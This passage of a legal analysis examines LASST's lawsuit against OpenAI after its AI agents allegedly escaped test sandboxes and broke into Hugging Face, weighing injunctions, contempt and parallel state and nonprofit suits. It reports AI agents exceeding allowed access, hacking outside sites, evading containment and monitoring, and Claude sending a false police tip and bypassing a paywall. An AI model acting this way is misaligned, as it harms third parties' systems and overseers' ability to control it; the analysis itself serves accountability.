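The dates for the Australian institute don't quite match. Information Age reports that an agent tried and failed there before it turned to the Medicare site, while Transluce's evidence comes from a day or two after the Medicare breach. Agents may have tried more than once.

The public learned of the New Mexico and Data USA attempts about four months after they happened. The US Education Department heard from Transluce on 25 September, more than three months after agents sent the department's website over 200,000 requests.

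Transluce does "not confidently attribute" the American and Canadian attempts to OpenAI, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026). The tactics were similar, but the data that the agents were trying to get from the Education Department appeared to match a question in a Google benchmark, so another developer's agents could have been working on it.

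Some of the other reported activity may not be hacking. Hale (2026) described activity that allegedly lasted three months in *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*. Thousands of scans can burden a website, but LASST would still have to show that agents entered somewhere without permission.

### More than 80 losses of control

In its November complaint, the California Attorney General's office alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the office that it had "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". The office also says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knows of. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

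If the allegation is accurate, it is evidence that the Hugging Face breach wasn't an isolated incident. But the number is hard to interpret, because the state's account of the admission doesn't define a loss of control. The July breach might count as one incident, or as about 700 if each agent that took part counts separately. An agent that took over a server inside OpenAI might also count, although it harmed nobody outside the company. If, for example, 75 of the incidents stayed inside OpenAI's network and five reached outsiders, the total would show that OpenAI's sandboxes often failed, but only five incidents would resemble the conduct LASST is suing over.

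The number doesn't give a failure rate either. Eighty incidents in billions of runs would be a very low rate, but OpenAI can run so many agents that even rare failures keep happening. A rising count could also reflect better monitoring rather than worse behaviour. In their November suit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs refer to reports of "dozens, then hundreds, then thousands" of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events under investigation across the industry. Without a shared definition of an incident, nobody can tell whether OpenAI's 80 is a large or small share of them.

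LASST filed its complaint before the state made this figure public, but it could ask for a list of the incidents in discovery.

### Whether the incidents point to another breach

LASST argues that OpenAI's agents will probably break out again unless the court intervenes. It has to argue this because an injunction is meant to prevent future harm, and the agents' access to Hugging Face ended in July. The other incidents support the argument because agents hacked different targets, during different kinds of work, over several weeks.

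OpenAI's best reply is that these incidents came before its fixes, so LASST has found more examples of a problem that OpenAI has already dealt with. The RubyGems attack, the Medicare breach and the three attempts that OpenAI confirmed had all taken place by 21 June. OpenAI began its corrections on 20 July and announced stricter controls on 18 August. It also paused key parts of its training for two weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*.

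The dates weaken LASST's argument, but they don't show that OpenAI's fixes worked. Much of the activity that Transluce traced dropped off around 22 June, four weeks before OpenAI began making the fixes. Something else must have caused the drop, perhaps the end of a training run, and a later run could have started the activity again. Transluce thinks the agents may have learned this behaviour over one or more training runs, though its evidence doesn't prove that. If they did, giving up the research model might not be enough.

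Transluce found similar traffic after the new controls, as late as 16 September, and Nolan reports that it may have continued until 20 September, with unsuccessful attempts to break into a cryptocurrency exchange. If LASST could show that the agents were OpenAI's, this would be its most valuable evidence. Transluce links only some of the activity it studied to OpenAI, and OpenAI did not immediately answer Fortune's questions about the report.

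When LASST sued, the lack of a confirmed incident after 18 August was weak evidence that none had occurred. It had taken between 94 and 123 days for the five earlier incidents to become public or, in the case of RubyGems, for outsiders to connect the incident to OpenAI. LASST filed only 42 days after OpenAI announced its new controls, so if agents had broken into another company's systems in early September, the public would probably not have known yet.

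That point will weaken over time, particularly if OpenAI's improved monitoring finds incidents faster. By the time a judge considers an injunction, OpenAI may be able to show many months of testing without another intrusion. It would need to disclose enough about its logs to convince the judge that someone had checked them for intrusions.

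## The injunction LASST asks for

LASST asks the court for three orders against OpenAI. The first, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer or network without authorisation, directly or through AI agents it develops, deploys, modifies or uses. Lotz reports the other two. One would bar OpenAI from "engaging in unlawful or unfair business practices", and the other from "knowingly employing an unfair business practice that threatens serious harm on the public".

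None of the requested orders specifies how OpenAI must test its models. Sunil (2026) writes in *OpenAI sued over AI agents’ alleged hack of Hugging Face* that the suit also seeks changes to development practices that LASST considers unsafe. The second and third orders might lead to such changes, but they don't mention sandboxes, classifiers or monitoring. The judge could add such terms, because LASST also asks for any other relief that is "just and proper".

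LASST does not appear to have asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would bind OpenAI during the case. (Florida's attorney general asked for one in a separate case the day before LASST sued.) A California judge considering such a request weighs how likely the plaintiff is to win against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. To get one, LASST would have to defend several untested theories within weeks, and it has no confirmed intrusion since August to show urgency.

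### What the UCL lets a judge order

Under section 17203 of the Business and Professions Code, a judge can issue an injunction against anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition. The judge can make whatever orders are necessary to prevent the practice, and can require the defendant to return money or property gained through it.

Damages, by contrast, compensate the victim even if the defendant gained nothing. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), a broker lost a commission of more than $30 million when a rival bidder allegedly used bribes to win a South Korean military contract. The California Supreme Court held that the broker could not recover the commission under the UCL because it had never owned that money. The court described the UCL as a streamlined way to stop unfair practices, not an "all-purpose substitute for a tort or contract action".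 OpenAI did not receive the staff time LASST lost, so it has nothing to give back. Only public prosecutors can seek civil penalties under the UCL.

Section 17203 requires private plaintiffs to follow the rules for class actions when they pursue claims for other people, and OpenAI might object that LASST is doing this by suing on behalf of the public. However, the California Supreme Court held in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017) that a plaintiff who has lost money can ask for an injunction protecting the general public without bringing a class action.

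#### Attorneys' fees

LASST's most likely way to recover attorney's fees is through section 1021.5 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, which lets a judge make the losing side pay the winner's fees when a lawsuit has enforced an important public right. The lawsuit must have significantly benefited the public or a large group, and the need for a private suit and the cost of bringing it must justify the award. If LASST won an injunction that protected other companies from OpenAI's agents, it would have a good case for fees. OpenAI could reply that a private suit was unnecessary because the California Attorney General sued over the same breach, but the state filed more than a month after LASST.

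Judges normally start calculating a fee award by multiplying the hours the lawyers reasonably worked by the market rate. If, hypothetically, LASST and Gerstein Harrow spent 1,000 hours on the case at $700 an hour, the starting point would be $700,000. That is far more than the few thousand dollars of staff time that gives LASST its right to sue. LASST is partly representing itself, but this may not matter much, because the California Supreme Court has allowed a company in a contract case to recover market rates for its in-house lawyers' work.

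A plaintiff can sometimes win attorney's fees without winning a judgment. In *Graham v. DaimlerChrysler* (2004), the carmaker offered to buy back trucks it had advertised with the wrong towing capacity, and the California Supreme Court held that buyers who had sued could get fees if their suit had prompted the offer. LASST would struggle to argue that its suit prompted OpenAI's fixes, because OpenAI began them in July and August, before the lawsuit. The court also required plaintiffs who rely on this theory to have made a reasonable attempt to settle before suing.

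### Whether OpenAI's agents are likely to do it again

The Court of Appeal ruled in *Madrid v. Perot Systems* (2005) that a past violation alone is not enough for an injunction under section 17203, even though the section includes the words "has engaged". An electricity customer had accused Perot Systems, which helped build the computer systems for California's deregulated power market, of helping energy companies exploit that market. The court held that the customer could not get an injunction because the complaint did not show that the alleged misconduct was continuing or likely to recur.

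Madrid lost on a demurrer. LASST has a better chance of surviving one because, as Constantin reports, it does allege that the agents will probably break out again, and the judge generally can't weigh OpenAI's evidence about its new controls at that stage.

That evidence will matter much more at trial, because the judge must assess the risk at the time of judgment. OpenAI's changes since July do not automatically defeat LASST's request. In *Marin County Board of Realtors v. Palsson* (1976), the California Supreme Court said that a court can still rule on a practice the defendant has stopped if the defendant could resume it at will. OpenAI could loosen its controls at any time, for example if they slowed its research. But LASST would need to persuade the judge that another violation was reasonably likely, not just possible.

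Whether the practice is likely to recur depends partly on how it is defined. OpenAI still runs cyber tests without classifiers, so if that is the practice, there is no need to predict whether it will resume. But that is also the practice OpenAI can best justify. LASST has a stronger case that testing without adequate monitoring was unfair, though OpenAI says it has fixed that problem.

OpenAI's decision in late September to cancel the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model could help either side. Sunil reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had not met the company's bar for "scope and authorization". OpenAI could present the cancellation as proof that its checks work, while LASST could point out that two months after the breach, OpenAI was still producing models that had trouble keeping to what they were allowed to do.

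### Whether the orders are clear enough

Someone who disobeys an injunction can go to jail, so its wording has to make clear what they must avoid. Judges are also wary of orders that merely tell a defendant to obey the law, because the defendant already has to, and such an order could turn any later violation into contempt of court.

The second order LASST wants has this problem badly. In *NLRB v. Express Publishing* (1941), a Texas newspaper publisher had refused to bargain with a union, and the federal labour board ordered it not to interfere with its employees' rights in any manner. The US Supreme Court narrowed the order, holding that breaking a statute in one way does not justify an order to obey all of it. A ban on "unlawful or unfair business practices" is broader still, because nearly any law that applies to a business can support a UCL claim, so OpenAI might be in contempt for paying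 its staff late. The San Francisco judge does not have to follow the federal case, but would probably refuse this order or narrow it for much the same reason.

The third order is narrower because it covers only practices that threaten serious public harm. OpenAI would still have to guess what "unfair" means, since the California courts have three competing definitions. An engineer could hardly be expected to know before starting a test whether a court would consider it unfair.

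The first order LASST requests has the best chance of being granted. Its wording is close to that of the anti-hacking law, so OpenAI could object that it, too, only tells the company to obey the law. But it covers one kind of conduct, which LASST says OpenAI has already engaged in. California courts are also willing to read an injunction's wording in context. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), the California Supreme Court found the word "annoying" clear enough in an injunction obtained by the city of San Jose, which barred gang members from "annoying" residents of a small neighbourhood, among other things.

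The judge might still want to clarify the wording. LASST uses the federal hacking law's term "without authorization", but California's law says "without permission", and lawyers could later argue over the difference. The order would also cover agents that OpenAI "develops", which may include agents its customers run. OpenAI would presumably violate the order only if it knew that a customer was using an agent to hack into someone's computer and let it continue, but the judge could state this in the order.

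### An agent breaks in a month later

Suppose the judge issues the first order on 1 March. On 1 April an OpenAI agent assigned to research house prices guesses the password to a small estate agency's server and copies its client list. A monitoring program alerts OpenAI's staff the next morning, and they stop the agent within half an hour.

OpenAI has probably not broken the order. The estate agency suffered the kind of intrusion LASST is trying to prevent, but nobody at OpenAI knew about it until it was almost over. A ruling in LASST's case that an AI agent's own knowledge counts as OpenAI's would make a difference. Without one, the word "knowingly" excludes most break-ins that staff did not foresee.

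If staff read the alert, understood that the agent was inside a stranger's server, and let it run for two more days to see the results, LASST would have a strong case, because OpenAI would have known about the access and allowed it to continue. If the alert showed only that the agent had reached the internet, the parties would again dispute how much OpenAI's staff had to know.

The third order might cover the first version of the example. It forbids knowingly *employing an unfair practice*, so LASST could argue that OpenAI only had to know how it was running its tests, not that an agent would break in. The judge would then have to decide whether those tests were unfair, and OpenAI would say the order had never made that clear.

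The first order may also not match the claim LASST is most likely to win. If the judge rejects the hacking claim because OpenAI's staff were only careless, but finds the testing unfair, a ban on *knowing* access would not address what OpenAI did wrong.

#### Contempt or a new lawsuit

LASST could ask the judge to punish OpenAI for the April break-in by holding it in contempt. LASST would have to prove that the order was valid and that OpenAI knew about it, was able to comply, and willfully disobeyed. California treats contempt as close to a criminal charge, so LASST would have to prove all of this beyond a reasonable doubt, as the California Supreme Court confirmed in *Mitchell v. Superior Court* (1989). A new UCL case would have a lower standard of proof, but LASST would have to show that it had lost money or property again.

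| | Contempt of the first order | New UCL lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| What LASST must show about OpenAI | It knew of a valid order, could comply and willfully disobeyed | It knowingly broke the anti-hacking law or used an unfair practice |
| Standard of proof | Beyond a reasonable doubt | More likely than not |
| New loss to LASST | Not required | Required |
| Likely result | Fine, possible jail for individuals, legal fees | Another injunction |

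Contempt would save LASST from repeating arguments it had already won, but the penalties are small. Under section 1218 of the Code of Civil Procedure, the usual maximum is $1,000 and five days in jail for each act of contempt, plus the other side's reasonable legal fees. The fine would be trivial for OpenAI, though the possibility of jail might worry the managers responsible for the tests.

Public prosecutors could seek a penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of a UCL injunction under section 17207 of the Business and Professions Code, even if a private group won the injunction. If a court treated each of 700 agents in a future attack as a separate violation, the maximum would be $4.2 million, but the section does not guarantee that a court would count violations that way.

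### The injunction against NSO Group

WhatsApp has obtained an injunction partly under the California law that LASST is relying on, and has already had trouble enforcing it. In May 2019 the Israeli company NSO Group exploited a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to install its spyware, Pegasus, on about 1,400 devices. *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Phyllis Hamilton, a federal judge in California, ruled in December 2024 that NSO had violated the state and federal anti-hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. A jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages. Hamilton reduced the punitive damages to nine times the compensation, which brought the total to about $4.4 million.

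She granted WhatsApp an injunction on 17 October 2025, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*. The detailed terms followed in November. According to Bloomberg Law's *NSO Group Set to Be Blocked From WhatsApp Over Phone Hacking* (2025), NSO may not create WhatsApp accounts, collect data from the service or develop software that interacts with it unless WhatsApp consents. It must also destroy any code that depends on WhatsApp.

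#### Why WhatsApp's case was easier

WhatsApp could easily show that NSO would target it again. Chapman (2025), in *US court bars NSO Group from installing spyware on WhatsApp*, quotes Hamilton's finding that there was "no dispute that the conduct is ongoing". OpenAI, by contrast, says it has fixed the weaknesses that led to the July breach. NSO also intended to get into WhatsApp's systems because its product depended on that access, but no one has shown that OpenAI's staff wanted their agents to enter Hugging Face.

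The terms are a useful model for LASST. They protect one named platform and ban particular acts, such as creating an account, without requiring WhatsApp to prove each time that NSO knew it was doing wrong. LASST could not simply copy them, because an order forbidding OpenAI's agents to interact with any outside computer without written permission would stop them from reading ordinary web pages. But a judge could impose such a ban on high-risk hacking tests, which OpenAI already intends to keep away from the internet.

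NSO fought the injunction hard because it threatened the company's business. NSO predicted "catastrophic" damage when it asked Hamilton to suspend the ban during an appeal, according to The Record's *Judge rules that NSO cannot continue to install spyware via WhatsApp*. She refused in December 2025 because NSO had not made a "strong showing" that it would win, as MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction against installing Pegaus spyware* (2025) reported. The appeal was before the Ninth Circuit in May 2026, when 11 civil society groups filed a brief supporting the injunction, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ, partners file amicus brief to protect encryption from Pegasus spyware* (2026). No ruling has been reported since then.

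OpenAI could not plausibly claim that a ban on knowingly hacking third parties would ruin it. That makes the first order LASST requests easier for a judge to grant, but it also suggests the order would change little about how OpenAI works.

#### Why the contempt motion failed

In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt over new phishing attempts. Its evidence was a statement from Andrew Blaich, a security investigator at WhatsApp's parent company, Meta. He had linked 23 new accounts to NSO but did not give details of his method. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) explains that WhatsApp feared those details would help spyware makers avoid detection.

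Hamilton refused the request on 16 October. She said WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting its evidence and had not met the federal standard for civil contempt, "clear and convincing evidence". As Rijo emphasises, she did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction.

LASST would have a harder time than WhatsApp enforcing an injunction. California's standard of proof is higher, and LASST doesn't run a platform where it could see an intrusion happen. It would have to get its evidence from the victim, outside researchers or OpenAI itself, whereas WhatsApp had evidence that it did not want to share. Outsiders needed about four months to get such evidence for the RubyGems attack. Without a duty to report intrusions, an injunction might go unenforced because LASST never found out about them.

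### An order about how OpenAI runs its tests

A judge could avoid several of these problems by setting conditions for high-risk tests. For example, the order could require OpenAI to isolate the agents from the internet, run a program that reads their reasoning, stop a test within 30 minutes of a serious unexplained alert, and let an outside auditor inspect the logs. OpenAI has already adopted versions of some of these measures, so the order would partly require it to keep its own promises.

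This would make contempt much easier to prove. In the estate agency example, LASST would only have to show that OpenAI willfully ran the test without its monitor, whether or not anyone expected the agent to break in. LASST could act before an intrusion if an auditor reported that the monitor was off. The auditor would also make up for LASST's lack of access to OpenAI's logs.

The injunction's conditions would have to be precise. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme, because the order did not say what was reasonable. The Federal Trade Commission had issued it after a billing file with the details of about 9,300 patients leaked from the laboratory through file-sharing software. The appeals judges imagined a contempt hearing in which each side called an expert and the judge had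 no clear rule for choosing between them. An order for OpenAI to test its models "safely" would have the same weakness.

Companies have accepted detailed orders of this kind in settlements. After losing its appeal, the hotel group Wyndham agreed in 2015 to 20 years of security obligations, including annual audits. A 20-year plan for AI testing would probably be out of date within a year or two, but section 533 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets a judge change an injunction when the facts change materially. The judge could also set the injunction to expire early.

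OpenAI would resist such an order more strongly than a ban on knowing access, because the order would put the judge in charge of how tests are run. An appeal could also delay the order for years. In *Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors* (2021), the California Supreme Court explained that an appeal normally suspends an order to take action, whereas an order that only forbids something usually stays in force. OpenAI might therefore not have to hire an auditor until its appeal was over. LASST could ask the judge to forbid high-risk tests unless the safeguards were in place, but an appeals court would consider what the order required and not just how it was phrased.

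### Whether it could change the industry

Whitmer told Lotz that he hopes an injunction would "incentivize OpenAI and … the industry to alter their development processes". An injunction against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic or Google. A San Francisco trial judge's reasoning would not bind other courts, though a published ruling on appeal would bind every trial judge in California. The November suit by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs tries to change the industry more directly, by seeking injunctions against five AI companies.

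A judgment against OpenAI might still lead other developers to change their practices, particularly if the judge held that running dangerous tests without monitoring was unfair. The same argument could work against them, and the evidence from the case might show which safeguards a court expects. But they would be reacting more to the judge's reasons than to the wording of the orders LASST requests.

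The first order could even work against Whitmer's aim by giving companies an incentive to monitor their agents less. A company that monitors its agents closely will learn about an intrusion sooner, and must then stop it or risk contempt. With little monitoring, it may never find out, and spending too little on monitoring is not willful blindness. An order that required monitoring would remove that incentive.

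## Other legal action over OpenAI's agents

Others acted over the July breach before LASST did, and others have sued since. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI less than two weeks after it disclosed its role. By the end of November, ten states had raised its agents' conduct in court, and four other nonprofits had sued OpenAI and four of its competitors. OpenAI also faces many suits alleging that ChatGPT harmed its users, but most do not involve agents.

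California's case is the most important of these for LASST. The state sued the same two defendants in the same court under the same law, but it does not have to show that it lost anything.

### The attorneys general's letter and Alabama's subpoena

The 15 attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman on 3 August. They asked OpenAI to preserve its records and stop its tests of advanced hacking until it could show they were under control, according to Novaknown's *Alabama Put OpenAI’s Agent Escape Under Subpoena* (2026). City & State PA (2026) reported that they also warned of "an imminent risk of substantial harm to our States" and suggested that OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

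The letter had no legal force of its own. OpenAI had stopped ExploitGym two weeks earlier, but it still runs hacking tests without classifiers, so it met the second demand only in part, unless its new sandbox and monitoring count as the proof of control that the states wanted. The demand to preserve records may be more useful, because LASST will need the same logs.

Alabama went further on 24 August by issuing a subpoena, a court-enforceable demand for documents. Its attorney general, Steve Marshall, called the breach an "AI lab leak" and is investigating whether OpenAI violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In mid-September Katherine Robertson, who was leading the investigation, said that Alabama "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought". The state wanted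 to know what had happened and how OpenAI would fix it before deciding whether to take further legal action (Knowles, *Katherine Robertson*, 2026).

Consumer-protection law is hard to apply to the breach itself because it mostly covers what a company sells and what it tells its customers. OpenAI did not trick Hugging Face into buying anything, and the research model that did most of the damage was never on sale, although the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model. A state that relies on such a law will usually need to find a misleading statement, such as a promise that OpenAI tests its models safely. The states that later sued have mostly taken this approach.

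### Florida's request to halt new models

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the breach. His complaint named five OpenAI entities and Altman, and contained ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. It asked for penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

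OpenAI tried to have the case heard in federal court. Florida called the company's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, July 2026). A federal judge then returned the case to the state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

On 28 September, the day before LASST sued, Uthmeier asked that court for a temporary injunction. The injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep children in Florida off ChatGPT, and stop the company from misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT is. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Uthmeier's evidence includes the breach of Hugging Face, the RubyGems attack and the Australian Medicare incident.

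LASST asks for nothing so drastic. A ban on developing models would affect OpenAI's whole business.

Uthmeier argues that OpenAI's leaders have already endorsed his request by calling for regulation: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." He has a good point about consistency, but an executive can want rules for the whole industry without agreeing to a court order against one company. In Alabama, by contrast, Robertson found it suspicious when technology companies asked for regulation and suggested that they might want a competitive advantage.

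OpenAI could also argue that an order about its agents has too little to do with the claims in the case, because Florida filed its complaint six weeks before the breach. The state could answer by amending the complaint. The phrase "independent guardrails" is vague too. To comply, OpenAI's engineers would need to know who has to approve the guardrails and what they have to prevent. But Florida courts often presume irreparable harm when the government seeks an injunction to enforce the law, which gives Uthmeier an advantage over a private plaintiff. No ruling on his motion had been reported by early December.

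### Eight more states

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. The lawsuits share lawyers and long passages of text. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling harmful products safe, especially for children. The states also raise concerns about agents and cite OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face.

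Iowa's suit is the closest of the eight to LASST's because it has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The state's consumer-fraud law defines an unfair practice much as federal trade law does. If the count relies on that definition, an Iowa judge may have to decide whether a break-in at another company injures consumers. LASST could face the same question if the San Francisco judge chooses the federal test of unfairness.

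### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On 12 November, four nonprofits sued five companies in San Francisco: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which develops the Grok models. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the children's online safety group Heat Initiative, and the Alliance for Secure AI. Whitmer of LASST and Harrow of Gerstein Harrow represent them, along with Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

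Like LASST, the nonprofits are suing under the UCL for an injunction, but their argument is much broader. They contend that all five companies know they cannot reliably control their AI systems and have "no realistic plan to prevent the continued harm". Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own warnings. Anthropic, for example, told prospective investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too great for the entire insurance industry to cover. The nonprofits also cite two incidents involving Anthropic's Claude, which sent a false tip to Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data.

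An injunction in this suit would also apply to OpenAI's competitors, but the nonprofits will probably have a harder time winning than LASST. LASST can point to one well-documented breach and the specific decisions that preceded it. The nonprofits have to show that each company engages in an unlawful or unfair practice, and a break-in by OpenAI's agents is little evidence of what Meta does. Warnings about human extinction may also lead a judge to think the case belongs with the legislature.

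Like LASST, the nonprofits must have lost money or property. If they also rely on staff time, they may be able to prove a loss more easily than LASST, because some of them do a lot of work unrelated to AI accidents. Public Citizen, for example, could more easily show that its staff had left another project. If the judge found that three of the four nonprofits had lost nothing, the fourth could probably continue the case.

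### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He had opened an investigation by early September and told reporters that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which draws on a Politico report. Bonta was one of the two attorneys general who had allowed OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier.

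Bonta's complaint overlaps a good deal with LASST's. Both accuse OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of making outsiders bear the consequences. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) states that "The public should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves". Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public and that its testing is a public nuisance, two claims that LASST has not made.

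#### Misleading the public

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure sandboxes but did not follow its own internal policies.

This may be the state's best claim, because it avoids the hardest question in LASST's case. Under the UCL's fraudulent prong, the state only has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive people. It doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI knew the statements were false or knew the agents would break into another company. Evidence that agents had been getting around the sandbox since May would help show that OpenAI's assurances were misleading, even if nobody at OpenAI had noticed at the time.

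LASST could not easily bring the same claim. In the *Tobacco II Cases* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that a private plaintiff who sues over a deceptive statement must have relied on it. LASST lost staff time because of the breach, not because it believed what OpenAI said about its sandboxes.

OpenAI could argue that the constitutional right to free speech protects its statements because they were part of a public debate about AI safety, not advertising. Nike tried a similar defence after a campaigner accused it of lying about conditions in the factories that made its shoes. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that a company's statements to customers about its own operations can count as commercial speech and therefore come under the UCL. A promise about how OpenAI tests its models looks quite similar to such statements. A general statement that OpenAI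 takes safety seriously would be much harder to prove false.

#### Public nuisance

A public nuisance in California is something that harms health or interferes with people's enjoyment of life or property and affects a considerable number of people at once. The interference must also be substantial and unreasonable. Traditional examples are polluted rivers and blocked roads, but governments have also used the law against companies whose products cause widespread harm.

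The best precedent for Bonta is *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which ten cities and counties sued three companies over lead paint. The companies or their predecessors had promoted the paint for use inside homes although they knew lead was dangerous to children. The Court of Appeal upheld an order making the companies pay to deal with the paint in homes built before 1951. The governments had to prove that the companies knew about the hazard, but not that they knew which houses would have the paint or which children it would harm. By that standard, Bonta might only have to show that OpenAI knew its tests were dangerous, which is less than LASST has to prove for its hacking claim.

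OpenAI's strongest objection is that the breach harmed a few companies, not the community. Lead paint was still on the walls when the cities and counties sued, but the agents left Hugging Face in July. The state answers that OpenAI's testing threatens anything that depends on a computer or an internet connection. But this is a claim about risk, and the judge will want to know how likely the harm is.

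The state also has evidence of effects beyond Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. The state alleges that some of the agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. If so, the agents harmed ordinary people more than the Hugging Face breach alone suggests.

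LASST probably couldn't have added a public nuisance claim, because a private party can bring one only if it suffered a different kind of injury than the general public did.

#### The dispute over the subpoenas

Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September. He alleges that the company then "thwarted" his investigation by withholding details of incidents it knew about and sending mostly public or redacted material.

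OpenAI describes its conduct as "extensive and transparent", citing its technical report, the separate independent report, and its notices to the organisations that its agents affected. The two accounts can be reconciled. OpenAI published far more about the breach than companies usually do, but it chose what to publish, and a public report does not replace the logs and internal messages behind it.

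Withholding documents from an investigator could affect the remedy, though it would not by itself prove that the testing was unfair or the public statements misleading. If the judge believed OpenAI disclosed incidents only when it suited the company, that would be a reason to order regular reports or outside audits. Bonta can now also ask for the documents through discovery, where a judge can punish a party for refusing to hand them over.

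#### Penalties and orders

The state wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, and the return of money that people and organisations lost. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that it also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible.

Under Section 17206 of the Business and Professions Code, only public prosecutors can seek these penalties. The amount is a maximum, and the judge has to consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was willful, and how much the defendant can afford.

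The total depends mostly on what counts as one violation, which the UCL does not define. If the judge counted each of the 700 agents that LASST says took part in the July breach, the maximum would be $1.75 million for each defendant. If the judge counted 80 losses of control, it would be $200,000, and either amount would be small for OpenAI.

The claim about misleading statements could cost OpenAI much more, because the judge might count violations by the number of people or messages involved. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), about misleading marketing of pelvic implants, the Court of Appeal upheld about $302 million in penalties, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. If a judge counted one million misled Californians, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion. The state would need to show that the statements reached those people, which is harder for a technical document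 about testing than for a sales brochure.

The state also seeks disgorgement, which requires a defendant to give up what it gained from its misconduct even if the money never belonged to a victim. Private plaintiffs can't get this under the UCL, but a law in force since 2024 allows the attorney general to seek it. The amount would be hard to calculate because OpenAI did not sell the July tests to anyone. The state could try to claim profits from customers who trusted OpenAI's assurances.

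Federal regulators have less power to punish a first offence, because the Federal Trade Commission generally can't fine a company for an unfair or deceptive practice unless the company has broken an earlier order or a specific rule. The commission opened an inquiry into OpenAI in 2023, and in September 2025 it demanded information from OpenAI and six other companies about companion chatbots. Both inquiries began before the breach and concern chatbots rather than agents.

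#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that the company would keep working with Bonta's office, a statement also reported in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California* (Farrell, 2026).

Other companies have this problem too, as the nonprofits' examples from Anthropic show. But that is a weak legal defence, since prosecutors don't have to sue everyone who may have broken a law. To win on this ground, OpenAI would have to show that Bonta deliberately chose it for an improper reason, and he can cite the scale of the attack on Hugging Face as an obvious proper one.

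The argument could help OpenAI more on fairness. If no laboratory knows how to contain its agents reliably, OpenAI can say that it did no worse than its competitors. The state would ask whether those competitors had also restarted a test two days after discovering that agents had taken over a server. OpenAI can't make the same fairness argument against the nonprofits' suit, because four of its competitors are also defendants.

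OpenAI's answer to the state's complaint was not yet due in early December. If the state served the complaint on the day it was filed, OpenAI had until 16 December to respond.

### How the four main cases compare

| Plaintiff | Main laws | Loss the plaintiff must show | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASST | UCL, borrowing the anti-hacking law | Its own lost money or property | Injunction and attorneys' fees |
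| Florida | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraud, public nuisance | None for penalties or an injunction over deceptive practices | Injunction, damages, disgorgement, penalties up to $10,000 per violation |
| Four nonprofits | UCL | Their own lost money or property | Injunction against five developers |
| California | UCL and public nuisance | None | Injunction, abatement, return of money, disgorgement, penalties up to $2,500 per violation |

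### How the cases could affect one another

#### One judge or several

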